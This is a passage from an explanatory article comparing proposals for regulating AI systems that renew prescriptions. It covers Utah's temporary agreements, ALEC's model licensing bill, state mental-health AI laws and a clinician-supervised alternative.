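Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an AI tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny. This risk applies to Legion, whose founders openly want to move from renewals to autonomous care. Its agreement limits which tasks the system can do, but a new version of the software could do the same task quite differently.

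### What could permanent rules look like?

Utah's agreements are temporary, so the state will eventually have to change its law or let the old rules return. Other proposals differ mainly in who they make responsible for the prescription.

| Approach | Who prescribes | FDA's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreements | A named physician, possibly by protocol | Unresolved | Temporary |
| Healthy Technology Act | The AI system | Must authorize the system | Bill in Congress |
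| ALEC draft | A licensed AI company | Authorization optional | Draft model bill |
| UpDoc's product | The patient's clinician, within set limits | Cleared the product | Cleared in 2026 |

The boldest plan comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and businesses that writes model bills. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would create a new class of health care provider. A company, not a doctor, would hold the license, starting with a provisional one in a regulatory sandbox. In phase 3, Legion's system would count as "fully autonomous" because no human would supervise each case, and it would always need a license.

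The draft makes the company clearly accountable, which is better than having a doctor who has never heard of the patient sign the prescription. But it would make the new providers hard to regulate. A rule that materially restricted what they could do would need a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board, and only four of the members must be licensed health professionals. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy.

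A state license would give a company a better claim to be "licensed by law" under the federal prescription rule, although courts might still require a human. ALEC's draft also declares clinical AI a professional service instead of a federally regulated device. That declaration is much weaker legally, because Congress decides what the FDA regulates and a state cannot exempt a product from federal law by reclassifying it.

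ALEC posts such drafts before its members debate them, and nothing public shows that it has adopted this one. In 2026, Idaho and Iowa considered similar bills based on a Cicero Institute template. Both legislatures adjourned without passing them, according to Manatt Health.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern also explored licensing for AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). They note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, and that language models strain the clearance system. Bressman wants a much more demanding license than ALEC's, one that requires AI prescribers to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors before they start.

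Several states have instead restricted AI in mental health care, though most of their laws concern therapy. Manatt Health reports that Colorado and Maine now bar licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. These laws may not apply to a service that only renews prescriptions.

Vermont's law could be a bigger obstacle to Legion's expansion. It prohibits companies from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of a study overseen by a review board. Renewing an antidepressant could plausibly count as a mental health service. The study exception is a sensible alternative to Utah's approach because a company could still collect evidence, but only after an ethics board had examined its plan.

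California already forbids AI systems from implying that they are licensed health care providers (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). State legislators also considered SB 903. Its April version would have allowed only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy, including through AI, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

UpDoc's arrangement may be the most promising model for psychiatric renewals. Dana's own psychiatrist could allow software to renew her sertraline for six months, set the conditions that should stop it, and receive a message at each renewal. This would fit the federal prescription rule far better than a general protocol, because a licensed practitioner who knows Dana would have made a decision about her specifically. But the arrangement would not help the people with the most to gain from Legion's service, those who have lost their psychiatrist.
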